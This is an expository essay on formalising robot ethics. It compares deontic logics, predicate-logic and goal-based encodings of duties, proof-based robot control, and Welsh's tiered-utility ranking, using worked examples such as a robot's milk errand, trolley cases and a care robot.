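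Leaving out D and also forbidding anyone to join two duties into an impossible one isn't enough either, as a derivation that van der Torre and Tan analyse shows. From O(*p*), inheritance gives O(*q* ∨ *p*), since "*q* or *p*" follows from *p*. Joining this to O(¬*p*) gives O(*q* ∧ ¬*p*), which can be fulfilled. Inheritance then gives O(*q*), so it is again obligatory that the shop burns down, even though no step produced an impossible duty.

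Van der Torre and Tan block this by splitting the reasoning into two phases. You may join duties in the first phase and weaken them in the second, but you may not join a duty to anything after weakening it. This preserves some reasoning that a robot needs. If it has a duty to fetch milk or order it online, and another duty not to leave the house, it can join the two and conclude that it ought to order online. However, the system has to keep track of how it derived each duty, because two identical formulas may allow different next steps.

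Reserving O for all-things-considered duties would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to resolve the conflict before writing down any duties, even though the robot is meant to resolve it.

### What to do after a breach

Robots also need duties that apply when something has already gone wrong. A robot ought not to break the milk bottle, but if it does, it ought to sweep up the glass. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it comes into force only when another obligation has been violated. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic has trouble with these even when no two duties really conflict. Bringsjord and colleagues retell his puzzle in a hospital:

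1. O(*s*): Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. O(*s* → *t*): it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. ¬*s* → O(¬*t*): if he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*: he doesn't perform it.

Applying K to the first two lines gives O(*t*), so Jones ought to tell the patient. Applying modus ponens to the last two gives O(¬*t*), so he ought not to. These results contradict each other under D. Yet the story is consistent, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has really happened. Jones isn't torn between two duties about telling, because a surgeon who is not going to operate plainly shouldn't announce an operation.

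The second line has its O outside the conditional and the third has it inside, so the placement may be the problem. Furbach and colleagues used a theorem prover called Hyper to compare three placements. In their example, a man ought not to steal but does. If he steals, he ought to be punished, and if he doesn't steal, he ought not to be punished.

| If he steals | If he does not steal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
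| steals → O(punished) | O(¬steals → ¬punished) | contradiction |
| O(steals → punished) | O(¬steals → ¬punished) | no contradiction, but the first rule already follows from the ban on stealing |
| steals → O(punished) | ¬steals → O(¬punished) | no contradiction, but the second rule already follows from the fact that he stole |

The version in the middle row is worse than redundant. K combines the ban on stealing with the second rule to give O(¬punished), so the thief ought not to be punished. Furbach and colleagues prefer the last version, which makes his punishment obligatory. But he also ought not to steal, so in every ideal world he is punished without having stolen. The redundancy is also more of a problem than it sounds. In ordinary logic, "if … then" is true whenever the "if" part is false, so the fact that he stole also proves "if he did not steal, he ought to be punished".

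Many logicians conclude that no combination of O and → can express a conditional duty. They add a two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), which means "*q* is obligatory given *p*" and isn't defined in terms of O and →. Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* combines this operator with a standard formalism for reasoning about how actions change the world, so that conditional duties can govern what an artificial agent does.

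Another response adds time. Until it is too late, Jones has a duty to operate, and from then on he has a duty not to say that he will. This works well for Jones but not for the gentle murder puzzle. Nobody ought to kill, but anyone who does ought to kill gently. Killing gently entails killing, so by inheritance a killer ought to kill. Time cannot separate these duties, because the act that breaks one is the same act that the other regulates.

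### The milk errand in formulas

Welsh's deontic predicate logic (DPL) expresses duties in predicate logic, without a deontic operator. He classes it as a "non-modal deontic logic", crediting the computer scientist Robert Kowalski, whose *Satisfiability for First-order Logic as a Non-Modal Deontic Logic* (2017) has the same phrase in its title. *Formalizing Complex Normative Decisions with Predicate Logic and Graph Databases* also uses predicate logic for the IF/THEN statements it recommends for simple norms.

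The idea of treating duties this way is older than his work. *Reasoning about actions and obligations in first-order logic* uses standard predicate logic to represent theories about which actions are obligatory, and describes a prototype in Prolog, a programming language built on logic. The obligation predicate in *A Framework for Deontic Reasoning in Predicate Logic*, the Georgetown dissertation mentioned earlier, takes the names of both an agent and an action.

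Here is Welsh's milk errand in that style. The notation is illustrative and may differ from the symbols in his thesis. "∀" means "for every", and the first two lines are general rules.

- Rescue: ∀*x* ∀*y* (Drowning(*y*) ∧ CanReach(*x*, *y*) → Obliged(*x*, rescue(*y*)))
- Obedience: ∀*x* ∀*y* ∀*a* (Owns(*y*, *x*) ∧ Orders(*y*, *x*, *a*) → Obliged(*x*, *a*))
- Facts at the pond: Drowning(child), CanReach(robot, child)
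- Facts about the errand: Owns(ann, robot), Orders(ann, robot, buyMilk)
- Limit: ¬(Does(robot, rescue(child)) ∧ Does(robot, buyMilk))

The rescue rule and the facts at the pond imply Obliged(robot, rescue(child)). The obedience rule and the facts about the errand imply Obliged(robot, buyMilk). The last line means that the robot can't do both now.

No contradiction follows, because every line is true in a situation where the robot has both duties, pulls the child out and doesn't buy the milk. A contradiction would require the program to derive a sentence and its negation. It derives two sentences that begin with "Obliged", but nothing in the list lets it derive the negation of either. The limit applies to what the robot does, and no rule lets the program infer the robot's actions from its duties.

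In standard deontic logic, the same story leads to a contradiction. Let *r* be "the robot rescues the child" and *m* "the robot buys the milk". A robot can't be in two places at once even in an ideal world, so ¬(*r* ∧ *m*) is true in all ideal worlds and therefore obligatory. But the two duties combine into O(*r* ∧ *m*), and D rules out having both O(*r* ∧ *m*) and O¬(*r* ∧ *m*). DPL as it stands can't express the combined duty, because "and" joins sentences and buyMilk names an act, just as "Ann" names a person.

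The word "Obliged" is essential here. A programmer who takes the advice about IF/THEN statements too literally might write "if a child is drowning, the robot rescues it" and "if the owner orders milk, the robot buys it". With the limit added, those two rules contradict each other at the pond, and a program using ordinary predicate logic can prove anything from a contradiction. Many control programs avoid this problem only because their IF/THEN rules are commands, not statements. When two rules apply at once, a separate procedure picks which one to carry out.

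When duties conflict, Welsh adds a comparison outside the logic. The rules first produce the reactive duties, and a deliberative step then calculates which act is better using tiered utility, his method of ranking by levels of human interests. The logic only has to list the conflicting duties and keep both until the ranking is done.

### What the programmer has to add

DPL avoids the contradiction by allowing far fewer inferences, and some of the ones it loses are useful. To rescue the child, the robot has to enter the water. A person who knows she ought to rescue the child doesn't need telling that she ought to get wet. The program does, and the programmer can supply the link with a rule such as:

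∀*x* ∀*a* ∀*b* (Obliged(*x*, *a*) ∧ RequiredFor(*b*, *a*) → Obliged(*x*, *b*))

This extends a duty to the acts that the duty requires, provided the program also contains facts such as RequiredFor(enterWater, rescue(child)). Somebody has to write thousands of these facts or find a way for the robot to learn them.

Prohibition can't be written as "obligatory not to", because the "not" can't attach to the name of an act. The Georgetown dissertation concludes that prohibition needs its own predicate. It considers several ways of negating an action and finds each of them deficient, because failing to do something, such as buying milk, is not itself an action. A program with separate predicates for "obliged" and "forbidden" will accept both about the same act. This is desirable for prima facie duties, but it also means that the program won't detect the mistake when a programmer types "obliged"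 instead of "forbidden".

Duties also end in different ways, as the dissertation points out. A robot discharges its duty to buy milk by buying it, but its duty to avoid hitting pedestrians continues after it has avoided one. The duty to rescue a child ends if a passer-by rescues the child first, and unless a rule removes that duty, the robot will keep trying to reach a child who is no longer in the water. The textbook system doesn't account for these differences either, so they are not a reason to prefer O.

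### Duties as goals

Kowalski and Ken Satoh also do without a modal operator, but in their approach a duty is a goal for an agent to make true. They state each duty that someone could break as a choice between keeping it and something worse. "You should wear a helmet on a motorcycle" becomes "if you ride, either you wear a helmet or you risk consequences worse than the discomfort of wearing one". The errand then consists of three goals:

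- rescue ∨ childDrowns
- buyMilk ∨ noMilk
- ¬(rescue ∧ buyMilk)

There are three scenarios: the robot rescues the child and brings no milk, brings the milk and lets the child drown, or does neither. Doing neither is worse than either of the others. To choose between the first two, the robot needs a preference ordering. Like Welsh with his ranking, Kowalski and Satoh keep this ordering outside the logic. They count something as obligatory if it is true in all the best scenarios. If the ordering ranks letting the child drown as worse than bringing no milk, only the first scenario is best, and rescuing the child is obligatory.

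However, if the ordering merely counts broken duties, the first two scenarios tie, and the only obligation is to either rescue the child or buy the milk. Kowalski and Satoh get a similar result for Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France choosing between joining the Resistance and looking after his mother. The result seems right, or at least defensible, in his case, but it would be monstrous at the pond. Their theory can't rule it out there, because they are deliberately neutral about where the ordering comes from.

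The approach handles Chisholm's puzzle. The goals are that Jones tells the patient if he operates and doesn't tell the patient if he doesn't operate, and the ordering ranks operating above not operating. In the best scenario, he operates and tells. Once it is clear that he won't operate, one removes operating from the list of available acts. In the only scenario left, he neither operates nor tells, so he ought not to tell. This is attractive for a robot because the breach changes its options but not its rules.

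It also helps with a puzzle about inheritance due to the Danish philosopher Alf Ross (not the Ross who proposed the theory of prima facie duties). If you ought to post a letter, then you ought to post it or burn it, since posting it makes "post or burn" true. This seems to imply that you could fulfil your duty by burning the letter. Kowalski and Satoh accept the inference but point out that no best scenario contains burning the letter, so burning it would not satisfy the goal.

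Some results are still odd. For example, if Smith has already been robbed and you ought to help him, "Smith has been robbed" is true in all the best scenarios, so it counts as obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh admit that this is unintuitive and reply that nobody has to bring about what is already the case. That seems fair for a robot choosing its next act, though a log entry listing the robbery as obligatory would be strange to read.

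A more practical worry is that the engineer must foresee breaches of duty. In the simplest version of gentle murder that Kowalski and Satoh consider, the goals require any killing to be gentle. If someone kills violently, no scenario satisfies the goals, so the program can't recommend an action. The engineer can prevent this by adding a severe penalty as a further alternative in advance.

### Robots that act only on proofs

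Bringsjord and colleagues propose that a robot perform only acts that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. The humans choose an ethical code and write it as formulas, then add general truths about time, events and actions, and particular facts such as a hospital's floor plan. Before each significant act, the robot searches for a proof, which people can read. If it can prove the act neither permissible nor forbidden, it pauses what it is doing and consults its human overseers.

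Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots, which they set in the then distant year 2020. The first looks after a patient on life support, and the second looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. The first robot could disconnect its patient to obtain organs for five other people. The second could delay the drug to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues consider four codes:

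| Code | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| J | the first robot disconnects life support |
| J* | what J requires, and the second robot delays the drug |
| O | the second robot does not delay the drug |
| O* | what O requires, and the first robot does not disconnect life support |

They grade the four possible outcomes, the best of which is that neither robot does anything terrible, and assume that robots meet their obligations. They then check whether the best outcome is provable from each code, and find that it is provable only from O*. Code O is decent in what it covers, but it doesn't mention the first robot, so it leaves the patient on life support unprotected. The example uses a richer logic, with an operator for "this agent ought to see to it that", to express whose duty it is. Furbach and colleagues later redid the example in standard deontic logic with Hyper and got the same result.

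The argument for this approach is about trust. A robot can pass every test it is given and still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that its premises describe. This is a real challenge to Welsh's plan to put robots through reasonable-person tests. But the proof only establishes that the robot will follow its code, and a robot proven to follow code J disconnects its patient.

The example also contains no clash of duties, since a robot can obey everything in O*. The pond case does contain one, and it raises an old problem in deontic logic. If the robot's formulas contradict each other, it can prove anything, including that disconnecting life support is permissible, so the rule about acting only on proofs would exclude nothing. Engineers can check a code for contradictions before they install it, and consistency checking is one of the uses Furbach and colleagues suggest for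 Hyper. But this check would not find the conflict, because the rules about rescue and milk are consistent until a child falls into the pond. The robot would have to repeat the check whenever its facts change, and suspending its activity to ask for help would leave the child in the water.

Bringsjord and colleagues name three difficulties with their proposal. The first is that robots will work with people who breach their duties, which the proposal did not yet provide for, so they raise Chisholm's puzzle. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a later description of this line of work, includes a layer with conditional logic. The second difficulty is speed, though they thought provers could handle the roughly four million formulas a robot might need. The third is that the method doesn't help when humans can't formulate a code. They advise against putting robots into life-or-death situations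 where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English. "Use reasonable care" is clear English but, as in the case of Alice in the fog, it doesn't specify how a machine should apply it.

### Whether the paradoxes return

DPL may avoid the paradoxes only because it is too weak to express the reasoning that produces them. If so, the paradoxes will return as soon as programmers add the links that a useful robot needs.

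Bringsjord and colleagues unintentionally provide some support for this. To run their logic on a standard theorem prover, they translate it into predicate logic. The deontic operators and words like "not" become functions, and a single predicate, T, marks theorems. The ban on disconnecting life support becomes T(o(r1, n(term))), where "o" is for "ought", "r1" is the first robot and "n" is for "not". If versions of K, D and the other principles are added to such a translation, the two orders about milk produce the same contradiction as before. So writing duties in predicate logic protects a robot only if certain links are left out, and the protection depends on which ones are added back.

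The rule about required acts seems safe. At the pond, it gives the robot a duty to enter the water and another to walk to the shop. The robot now has more conflicting duties, but each new one depends on a specific fact about what an act requires. Rescuing a child does not require burning down a shop, so the rule creates no duty to burn one down and avoids deontic explosion.

A link between general and specific acts is riskier. If a robot ought to phone an ambulance, it ought to use the phone, and ideally the program would infer this. But suppose that the robot must not push people, and that if it does push someone, it must push gently. Once the robot has started to push, it has a duty to push gently, and because pushing gently is a kind of pushing, the link gives it a duty to push. This is a milder form of gentle murder. It doesn't produce a contradiction, since the program allows an act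 to be both obligatory and forbidden, but the ranking will weigh the bogus duty as if it were real. The programmer could stop the link from applying to duties that arise from a breach, but would have to mark those duties.

Jones has a similar problem. In DPL, a programmer can write that he is obliged to tell the patient if he operates and forbidden to tell the patient if he doesn't. Jones doesn't operate, so only the prohibition applies, as it should. But while he is still planning, he needs to know that if he has a duty to operate, he also has a duty to tell. If the programmer adds that link without saying when the duty to operate lapses, Jones is both obliged and forbidden to tell. A ranking method would then have to weigh the two duties against each other, although there was never a real conflict.

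Explosion returns if we add two principles that look like common sense. The first forbids any act that would prevent the agent from doing what it is obliged to do. The second, a version of D, rules out being both obliged and forbidden to do the same thing. At the pond, buying milk is forbidden by the first principle because it prevents the rescue, but the second implies that it is not forbidden because Ann ordered it. The program can then prove from this contradiction that the robot is obliged to do any act at all.

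The solution is to apply D only to the final verdict, as with the lunch appointment, and to give the verdict its own predicate. A defender of standard deontic logic could use two operators in much the same way, so the solution owes at least as much to W. D. Ross's distinction as to predicate logic. It still seems easier to get right in DPL, where duties are joined or weakened only by rules a programmer has written.

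Predicate logic also brings its own difficulty, because it lets you substitute one name for another when both refer to the same thing. Suppose that the robot can only pull the child out by the arm, and that this will bruise the child. If "rescuing the child" and "bruising the child" name the same act, and bruising children is forbidden, then rescuing this child is forbidden too. Logicians who add quantifiers to systems with an O operator face a related problem. According to *Report on “Axiomatizing Conditional Normative Reasoning”*, there are reasons to think that "ought" permits such substitutions, but allowing them carelessly can make a system collapse, erasing the difference between what is true and what is obligatory.

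DPL has no operator to collapse in that way, and a programmer can avoid the substitution by letting the names stand for kinds of act. Rescuing and bruising are different kinds, even when a robot does both with one pull. But the program then needs a separate fact, that pulling this child out by the arm will cause a bruise, before it can count the bruise against the rescue. Welsh's thesis represents such facts in graphs of causation and class membership, then converts the graphs into statements a computer can process. A robot whose causal graph omitted such injuries would pull the child out just as promptly, even if the only way to do so were by the neck.

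## Ranking duties by tiers of human interests

At the pond, the robot's rules give it two duties but don't determine which one it should follow. Welsh's deliberative step then compares the available acts using an "is better than" relation, written ≻. For example, "Rescue ≻ buy milk" means rescuing the child is better than buying the milk. The robot carries out the best act, which is its duty all things considered.

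The robot calculates that rescuing is better, rather than proving it, using a moral ontology, a structured inventory of the kinds of things that matter morally. Because this calculation is kept outside the logic, engineers can revise the values without changing the rules that produce the duties. A wrong value won't create a contradiction from which the program can prove any statement, but it may lead to a bad act, and the logic doesn't protect against a bad ranking.

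### From graphs to duties

The robot needs a description of its situation before it can compare anything. Welsh thinks moral reasoning requires at least representations of classification, causation and evaluation. He uses graphs in which arrows connect things, states and acts. His causal graphs are directed and acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point and nothing can cause itself. *Formalizing Complex Normative Decisions with Predicate Logic and Graph Databases* proposes keeping such graphs in a database that stores relations between items directly, and adds another relation between states and acts.

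| Relation | What it records | Entry at the pond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | what kind of thing something is | drowning is a mortal danger |
| State-act transition | how an act changes the situation | pulling the child out moves it from the water to the bank |
| Causation | what leads to what | staying under water leads to death |
| Evaluation | how good or bad something is | a death is very bad; a fridge without milk is slightly bad |

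A program can turn each arrow into a statement that the rules can include, such as IsA(drowning, mortalDanger). The engineer can then replace the rule about drowning with a more general rule that the robot ought to rescue any reachable human in mortal danger. To cover people in burning cars later, she adds an arrow from that situation to mortal danger without changing the rule.

Welsh's claim that representing knowledge is more critical than inference looks plausible here. A robot that mistakes the child for a doll will leave the child in the water, however good its logic is. In Bartneck's 2021 interview, Welsh blames misclassification for the high-profile crashes of autonomous vehicles up to that time, and remarks that the rules of driving are not very complex.

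But rules of inference matter too, because facts about pushing can't settle whether a duty to push gently implies a duty to push. The evaluation arrows raise a different worry. Someone who enters that a death is far worse than a fridge without milk has already made the reasonable person's judgement about the pond. As with the duties themselves, that seems fair only if the same entry also works in many other cases.

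### What the description leaves out

Welsh describes his method's answers as "all things represented", which is more modest than "all things considered". In Bartneck's 2020 interview, he explains that someone supplies a report expressing the whole situation in logic, including, for example, that a runaway trolley can't stop and that the robot can throw a switch. The program then answers the question based on that report.

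Treating the report as complete means assuming that anything it doesn't state is false, which is called a closed-world assumption. If the report mentions nobody on the bank of the pond, the program concludes that nobody is there. Ordinary predicate logic doesn't allow this inference because it leaves open anything the statements don't settle. The program couldn't show that an act harms nobody unless someone had written that down. A robot needs some assumption of this kind to get anything done.

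The 2021 interview includes a passage from Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* in which one robot poisons an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison, and another hands the arrow to a boy. A closed-world assumption would wrongly treat both acts as harmless, since neither robot's description mentions poison. A robot could instead ask its owner about every liquid it handles, but Bartneck points out that an autonomous vehicle that stopped to ask about every unknown situation would never get anywhere.

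An engineer can compromise by having the robot treat unlisted facts as false for some predicates but not for others. The robot has few owners and someone keeps the list up to date, so it can assume that anyone missing from the list is not an owner. Nobody can list every poison, so the robot should treat an unlisted liquid as unknown. The choice of predicate also matters. Suppose the report doesn't mention whether a certain man accepted a danger. If the predicate is "accepted the danger", the robot assumes he didn't accept it, but if the predicate is "innocent bystander", the robot assumes he isn't one and may treat him worse.

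Welsh says that the method does not yet work in the open world, where a robot may meet a situation unlike any that people have described for it. His example is a robot that expects a switch and a train line but finds a trapeze and a spike. People can evaluate something new because, unlike robots, they feel pleasure and pain. Disgust, anger and people's interests also affect these evaluations. Welsh counts dozens of such concepts, and the robot needs a representation of every one because any of them might matter in a particular case. He compares the project to finding longitude at sea, a problem that well-funded efforts failed to solve for about two centuries, and he expects morality to be harder because it has more variables.

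The trapeze is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. AI models can now describe an unfamiliar scene from a photograph, so an engineer no longer has to write every report by hand. The models can still leave things out, and a photograph may not show the poison on an arrow.

### Moral force and the six tiers

Once the robot has its duties and its description, it ranks the options by what Welsh calls tiered utility. This is based partly on moral force, a simple, approximate measure of how much good or harm an action does. Moral force resembles the utility of classic utilitarianism, which Welsh doesn't think is enough by itself. In the 2020 interview, he describes Jeremy Bentham's principle of utility as an attempt to solve ethics with "one line of code" and says people have been pointing out its bugs for years.

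The other ingredient is lexical priority, which Welsh takes from the American philosopher John Rawls. The name comes from the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Asimov's laws, as he states them, have the same structure. A robot must obey orders unless that would break the First Law, so even a very important order can't justify a slight injury. (His story *Runaround* doesn't stick to this. A robot gets a casual order to go somewhere dangerous, its drive to protect itself is unusually strong, and it ends up circling at the distance where the two balance.)

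Welsh connects lexical priority to six tiers of interests: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants. These seem to run from highest to lowest, and the examples below assume that order. The last four would then roughly follow the psychologist Abraham Maslow, one of Welsh's sources, who held that people generally see to food and safety before friendship, and to friendship before fulfilling their potential. Placing autonomy above physical needs would resemble Rawls's ranking of basic liberties above economic advantages.

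The simplest way to combine the ingredients is to use moral force within a tier and lexical priority between tiers. Each option *A* gets six scores, from *A*₁ for fairness to *A*₆ for wants. Then

*A* ≻ *B* if *A*ᵢ > *B*ᵢ at the first tier *i* on which their scores differ.

Welsh's calculation may well be more elaborate, but this version is enough to show what the tiers contribute and where they cause problems. Here is the milk errand with invented numbers.

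| Tier | Rescue the child | Buy the milk | Do neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic physical needs | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic social needs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Rescuing the child ranks above the other two options on basic physical needs, and buying the milk ranks above doing neither on wants. Adding up each column would give the same order, so this case provides no reason to prefer tiers to plain utility.

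Suppose a robot is filming a cup final for a million viewers and could leave its camera to save a child's life. If each viewer's loss from the interruption is scored at 0.01 and the loss of the child's life at 1,000, the viewers' losses add up to 10,000, so a robot that maximised the total would keep filming. With tiers, the robot would save the child however large the audience was, because basic physical needs rank above the viewers' interest in the match. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon used a similar case to argue against adding up small benefits. In his example, a man is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and helping him would interrupt a football match that a great many people are watching.

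The tiers stop many small interests from adding up to outweigh a large one only when the small interests belong to a lower tier. If the million people were slightly thirsty rather than watching football, and the robot were bringing them water, their total of 10,000 would fall under basic physical needs along with the child's 1,000, and would again outweigh it.

The verdict also depends on which tier the engineer assigns an interest to. The table treats Ann's order as a want, but giving orders to her own robot is also a way of running her own life, so disobeying her arguably reduces her autonomy slightly. If the engineer enters −1, or even −0.001, for this under autonomy in the rescue column, buying the milk wins on the second tier and the child drowns. Welsh was right to stress representation, but it is alarming that one classification can decide whether the child lives.

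### Who accepted the danger

Trolley problems test whether the ranking can distinguish cases with the same number of deaths. In the 2020 interview, Welsh begins with Switch. A runaway trolley will kill five people in one tunnel unless someone throws a switch that sends it into another tunnel, where it will kill one. Welsh says that the program needs a value for a human life, a value for throwing the switch and little else. Five deaths are worse than one, so the program should throw the switch.

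He then compares Switch with two other cases in which one death would save five people. In one, a surgeon can kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. In the other, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people reject both acts. Welsh thinks the main difference is risk. He assumes that everyone involved in Switch freely accepted some risk, so he considers it reasonable to minimise the damage. The healthy person and the man on the bridge were uninvolved until someone else brought them into the situation.

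Welsh mentions innocence and fairness along with risk, so fairness seems the natural heading for the difference. The scores are again invented, with one point for each death.

| Case | Option | Fairness | Basic physical needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | throw the switch | 0 | −1 |
| Switch | do nothing | 0 | −5 |
| Surgeon | take the organs | −1 | −1 |
| Surgeon | refuse | 0 | −5 |
| Footbridge | push the man | −1 | −1 |
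| Footbridge | leave him alone | 0 | −5 |

The program approves throwing the switch because of basic physical needs. It rejects taking the organs and pushing the man as unfair before it counts any deaths. Most people give the same verdicts, and the program needed only one extra fact about each person to reach them. Welsh admits that robots are better with quantities than with qualitative concepts like innocence, but he points out that a program can still check a simple true-or-false condition, whether the person assumed a risk.

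Changing the stories slightly makes this explanation less convincing. In many retellings of Switch, a villain has tied all six people to the tracks. None of them accepted any risk, yet throwing the switch still seems at least permissible. Now suppose the man on the footbridge is a railway worker who knew his job was dangerous. Pushing him off still seems wrong, because he accepted the ordinary dangers of working near trains, but not the risk that a colleague would push him in front of one. A true-or-false entry can't capture that distinction, so an engineer would have to record which risks each person accepted.

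A better explanation of the footbridge case may be that pushing the man uses him as a tool. The trolley stops only because his body is in the way, whereas in Switch the five would also survive if the other tunnel were empty. A program could check for this by deleting the person from its causal graph and seeing whether the plan still works. This idea fits Welsh's moral theory, which includes Immanuel Kant's prohibition on treating people as a mere means. The check isn't perfect, though. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley spares them only because it hits the one person on the loop. The check treats this case like the footbridge, but Thomson thought that throwing the switch was still acceptable.

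### When a trifle outranks an injury

The priority that protects the child against the football audience gives bad results when the loss on the higher tier is trivial. Suppose an old man has told his care robot never to touch him, and he stumbles at the top of the stairs. Grabbing his arm would override his wishes for a second or two, and letting him fall would break his hip. A reasonable person would grab his arm, but the robot lets him fall because autonomy outranks basic physical needs. Similarly, a robot collecting insulin for someone in an emergency would wait its turn at the pharmacy because going to the front is slightly unfair to the people in the queue, while a reasonable person would ask to go first.

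Small probabilities add to the problem. The walk to the shop carries a tiny chance of knocking someone over. If the chance of a fatal accident is one in a million and a death counts for 1,000, the expected harm is 0.001. Because that is a loss on basic physical needs, no quantity of milk can make up for it, and the robot stays at home. Learned Hand's formula has its faults, but it allows people to run very small risks for worthwhile purposes, as ordinary life requires.

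The robot would have trouble justifying the errand even if the walk were perfectly safe, because somebody in the world always has an unmet physical need, which outranks Ann's want for milk. Welsh responds to the case of the robot that leaves for Africa by distinguishing the scope of a robot servant from that of a robot citizen. This seems sensible, but the limit on a servant's scope can't come from the tiers. The limit has to restrict which options the robot compares, and it has to do so without excluding the rescue of the child in the pond, which is also not what the robot was bought to do.

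Ignoring small differences on the higher tiers is the obvious fix for the case of the man on the stairs, but it can leave the robot without a best option. In an example from the same interview, Bartneck asks whether a robot should intervene when he eats fast food. Welsh answers that one greasy burger does little harm, while one every night for ten or twenty years might cause a heart condition. But a robot that kept nagging would also be annoying, and Bartneck might feel that he, not the robot, is the boss of his life. Suppose the robot scores three options as follows and treats any difference of less than 5 on autonomy as a tie.

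| Option | Autonomy | Basic physical needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Nag | 4 | 10 |
| Throw the burgers away | 0 | 20 |

Nagging and saying nothing tie on autonomy, but nagging is better for his health, so nagging wins. Throwing the burgers away ties with nagging on autonomy and is better still for his health, so it beats nagging. But it scores 8 points lower on autonomy than saying nothing does, too big a gap to ignore, so saying nothing beats throwing the burgers away, and each option loses to one of the others.

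Sorting the scores into fixed bands prevents such circles. If an autonomy score of 5 or more counts as high and anything less counts as low, saying nothing is the only option that scores high, so it wins. Coarse bands suit a measure meant to be simple and approximate, but someone has to choose the boundaries. If the boundary moves from 5 to 3, nagging also scores high, and it wins because it is better for his health.

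### Parfit, Scanlon and Rawls

The tiers are only one part of Welsh's moral theory, which he calls triple theory ++. He reports that his code gives the theory tentative support. It builds on the triple theory of the English philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 2011 that the best versions of three rival traditions agree. For Parfit, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that would make things go best if everyone followed them, that everyone could rationally want to be universal laws, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

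The first condition comes from consequentialism, for which Parfit's model was the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. The condition's main component in Welsh's version is moral force. Welsh takes from Kant the formula of universal law, which tests whether someone could want everybody to act on the same principle, and the ban on treating people as a mere means. He takes proper motivation and reasonable rejection from Scanlon, and fills in the former with ideas from Maslow, the philosopher Soran Reader's theory of needs, and positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well.

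Reasonable rejection connects most directly with the reasonable person. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare their objections to it with other people's objections to the alternatives. In the milk errand, one principle is that robots should finish their errands whatever happens. The child could object that it will die if the robot follows this principle. An alternative is that robots should interrupt errands to save lives. Ann could object that she would sometimes have to wait for her milk. The child's objection is far stronger, so the child can reasonably reject the first principle, while Ann can't reasonably reject the second.

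A programmer who wants a definition of "reasonable" gets one that contains the same word. Scanlon relies on people to judge how strong an objection is, and a robot can't do that. Welsh adds lexical priority, a local veil of ignorance and a floor constraint, all derived from Rawls, to make the test more detailed and easier to implement in a machine. With the tiers, the program can at least compare the objections at the pond, because the child's concerns a basic physical need and Ann's concerns a want. Whether that comparison is reasonable depends on the tiers.

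Scanlon and utilitarians also disagree about adding people's objections together. Scanlon compares the objections of individuals, so no number of disappointed football fans can outweigh the man in the transmitter room. In Switch, this makes it harder to explain why five should count for more than one, since each of the six has the same complaint. Scanlon argues that an additional person can break a tie. Moral force can be added up, which makes it easy to explain why five count for more than one, but it also means that the million thirsty people outweigh the child. A robot would need a rule for when to add objections together, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

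*Formalizing Complex Normative Decisions with Predicate Logic and Graph Databases* argues that using several moral theories is more powerful and practical than using one. The footbridge case supports this, since a ban on using people explains it better than risk does. But each added component gives the programmer another way to reach the verdict she wants. If moral force doesn't give that verdict, she can appeal to the tiers, and then to the floor. To keep this from becoming arbitrary, she has to decide in advance which component prevails when they disagree, which is the problem of conflicting duties again, but between principles.

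### The floor and the veil

A floor constraint sets a minimum that nobody may fall below while people pursue some other aim. For example, a government could maximise average income while ensuring that everyone has enough to eat. The robot could apply a floor before it consults the tiers by ruling out any option that leaves someone below a minimum level of physical safety when another option wouldn't.

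With this addition, the robot grabs the old man's arm, because a broken hip would put him below the floor and a moment's unwanted contact wouldn't. But suppose he is thinking clearly and refuses a life-saving operation. Common-law courts generally let competent adults do this, but a robot applying the floor would take him to surgery anyway. The engineer could apply the floor only to harm that people haven't chosen. Then the robot has to decide whether someone who says "never touch me" has chosen to fall down the stairs. He almost certainly hasn't, but the robot has to understand what he meant to work that out.

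Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose the principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it, which keeps self-interest out of the choice. Behind a local veil, people would choose a rule for a single case without knowing their own place in it. At the pharmacy, nobody would know whether they were in the queue or needed the insulin. Nearly everyone would let the robot go first, since protection against dying matters more than a few minutes' wait. So the veil gives the right answer here, unlike the priority of fairness. It helps less with the man on the stairs, because only his interests are at stake and there is no other place in the case that he might occupy.

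The pandemic is a harder case. In the 2021 interview, Bartneck brings up the film *I, Robot*, in which a central AI called VIKI imposes a curfew to protect people from themselves. Welsh compares this with New Zealand's lockdown under Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern, who made people stay at home to serve a greater good. He says the dispute is about whether liberty has priority over life. In his view, objectors to lockdowns value freedom highly, but their position means letting the grandparents die. He finds this "a bit monstrous", though he acknowledges that many people disagree violently.

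If autonomy always outranks basic physical needs, the objectors are right no matter how many grandparents die. Welsh's verdict therefore conflicts with the plain reading of his tiers, and his system can reach that verdict only if something limits the priority of autonomy. The floor could do that, since death is below any sensible minimum. But a long lockdown can also push people below the floor, such as someone shut in with a violent partner or someone who misses cancer treatment. When every option leaves somebody below the floor, the floor doesn't rule out any option, so the robot has to count people or weigh their losses.

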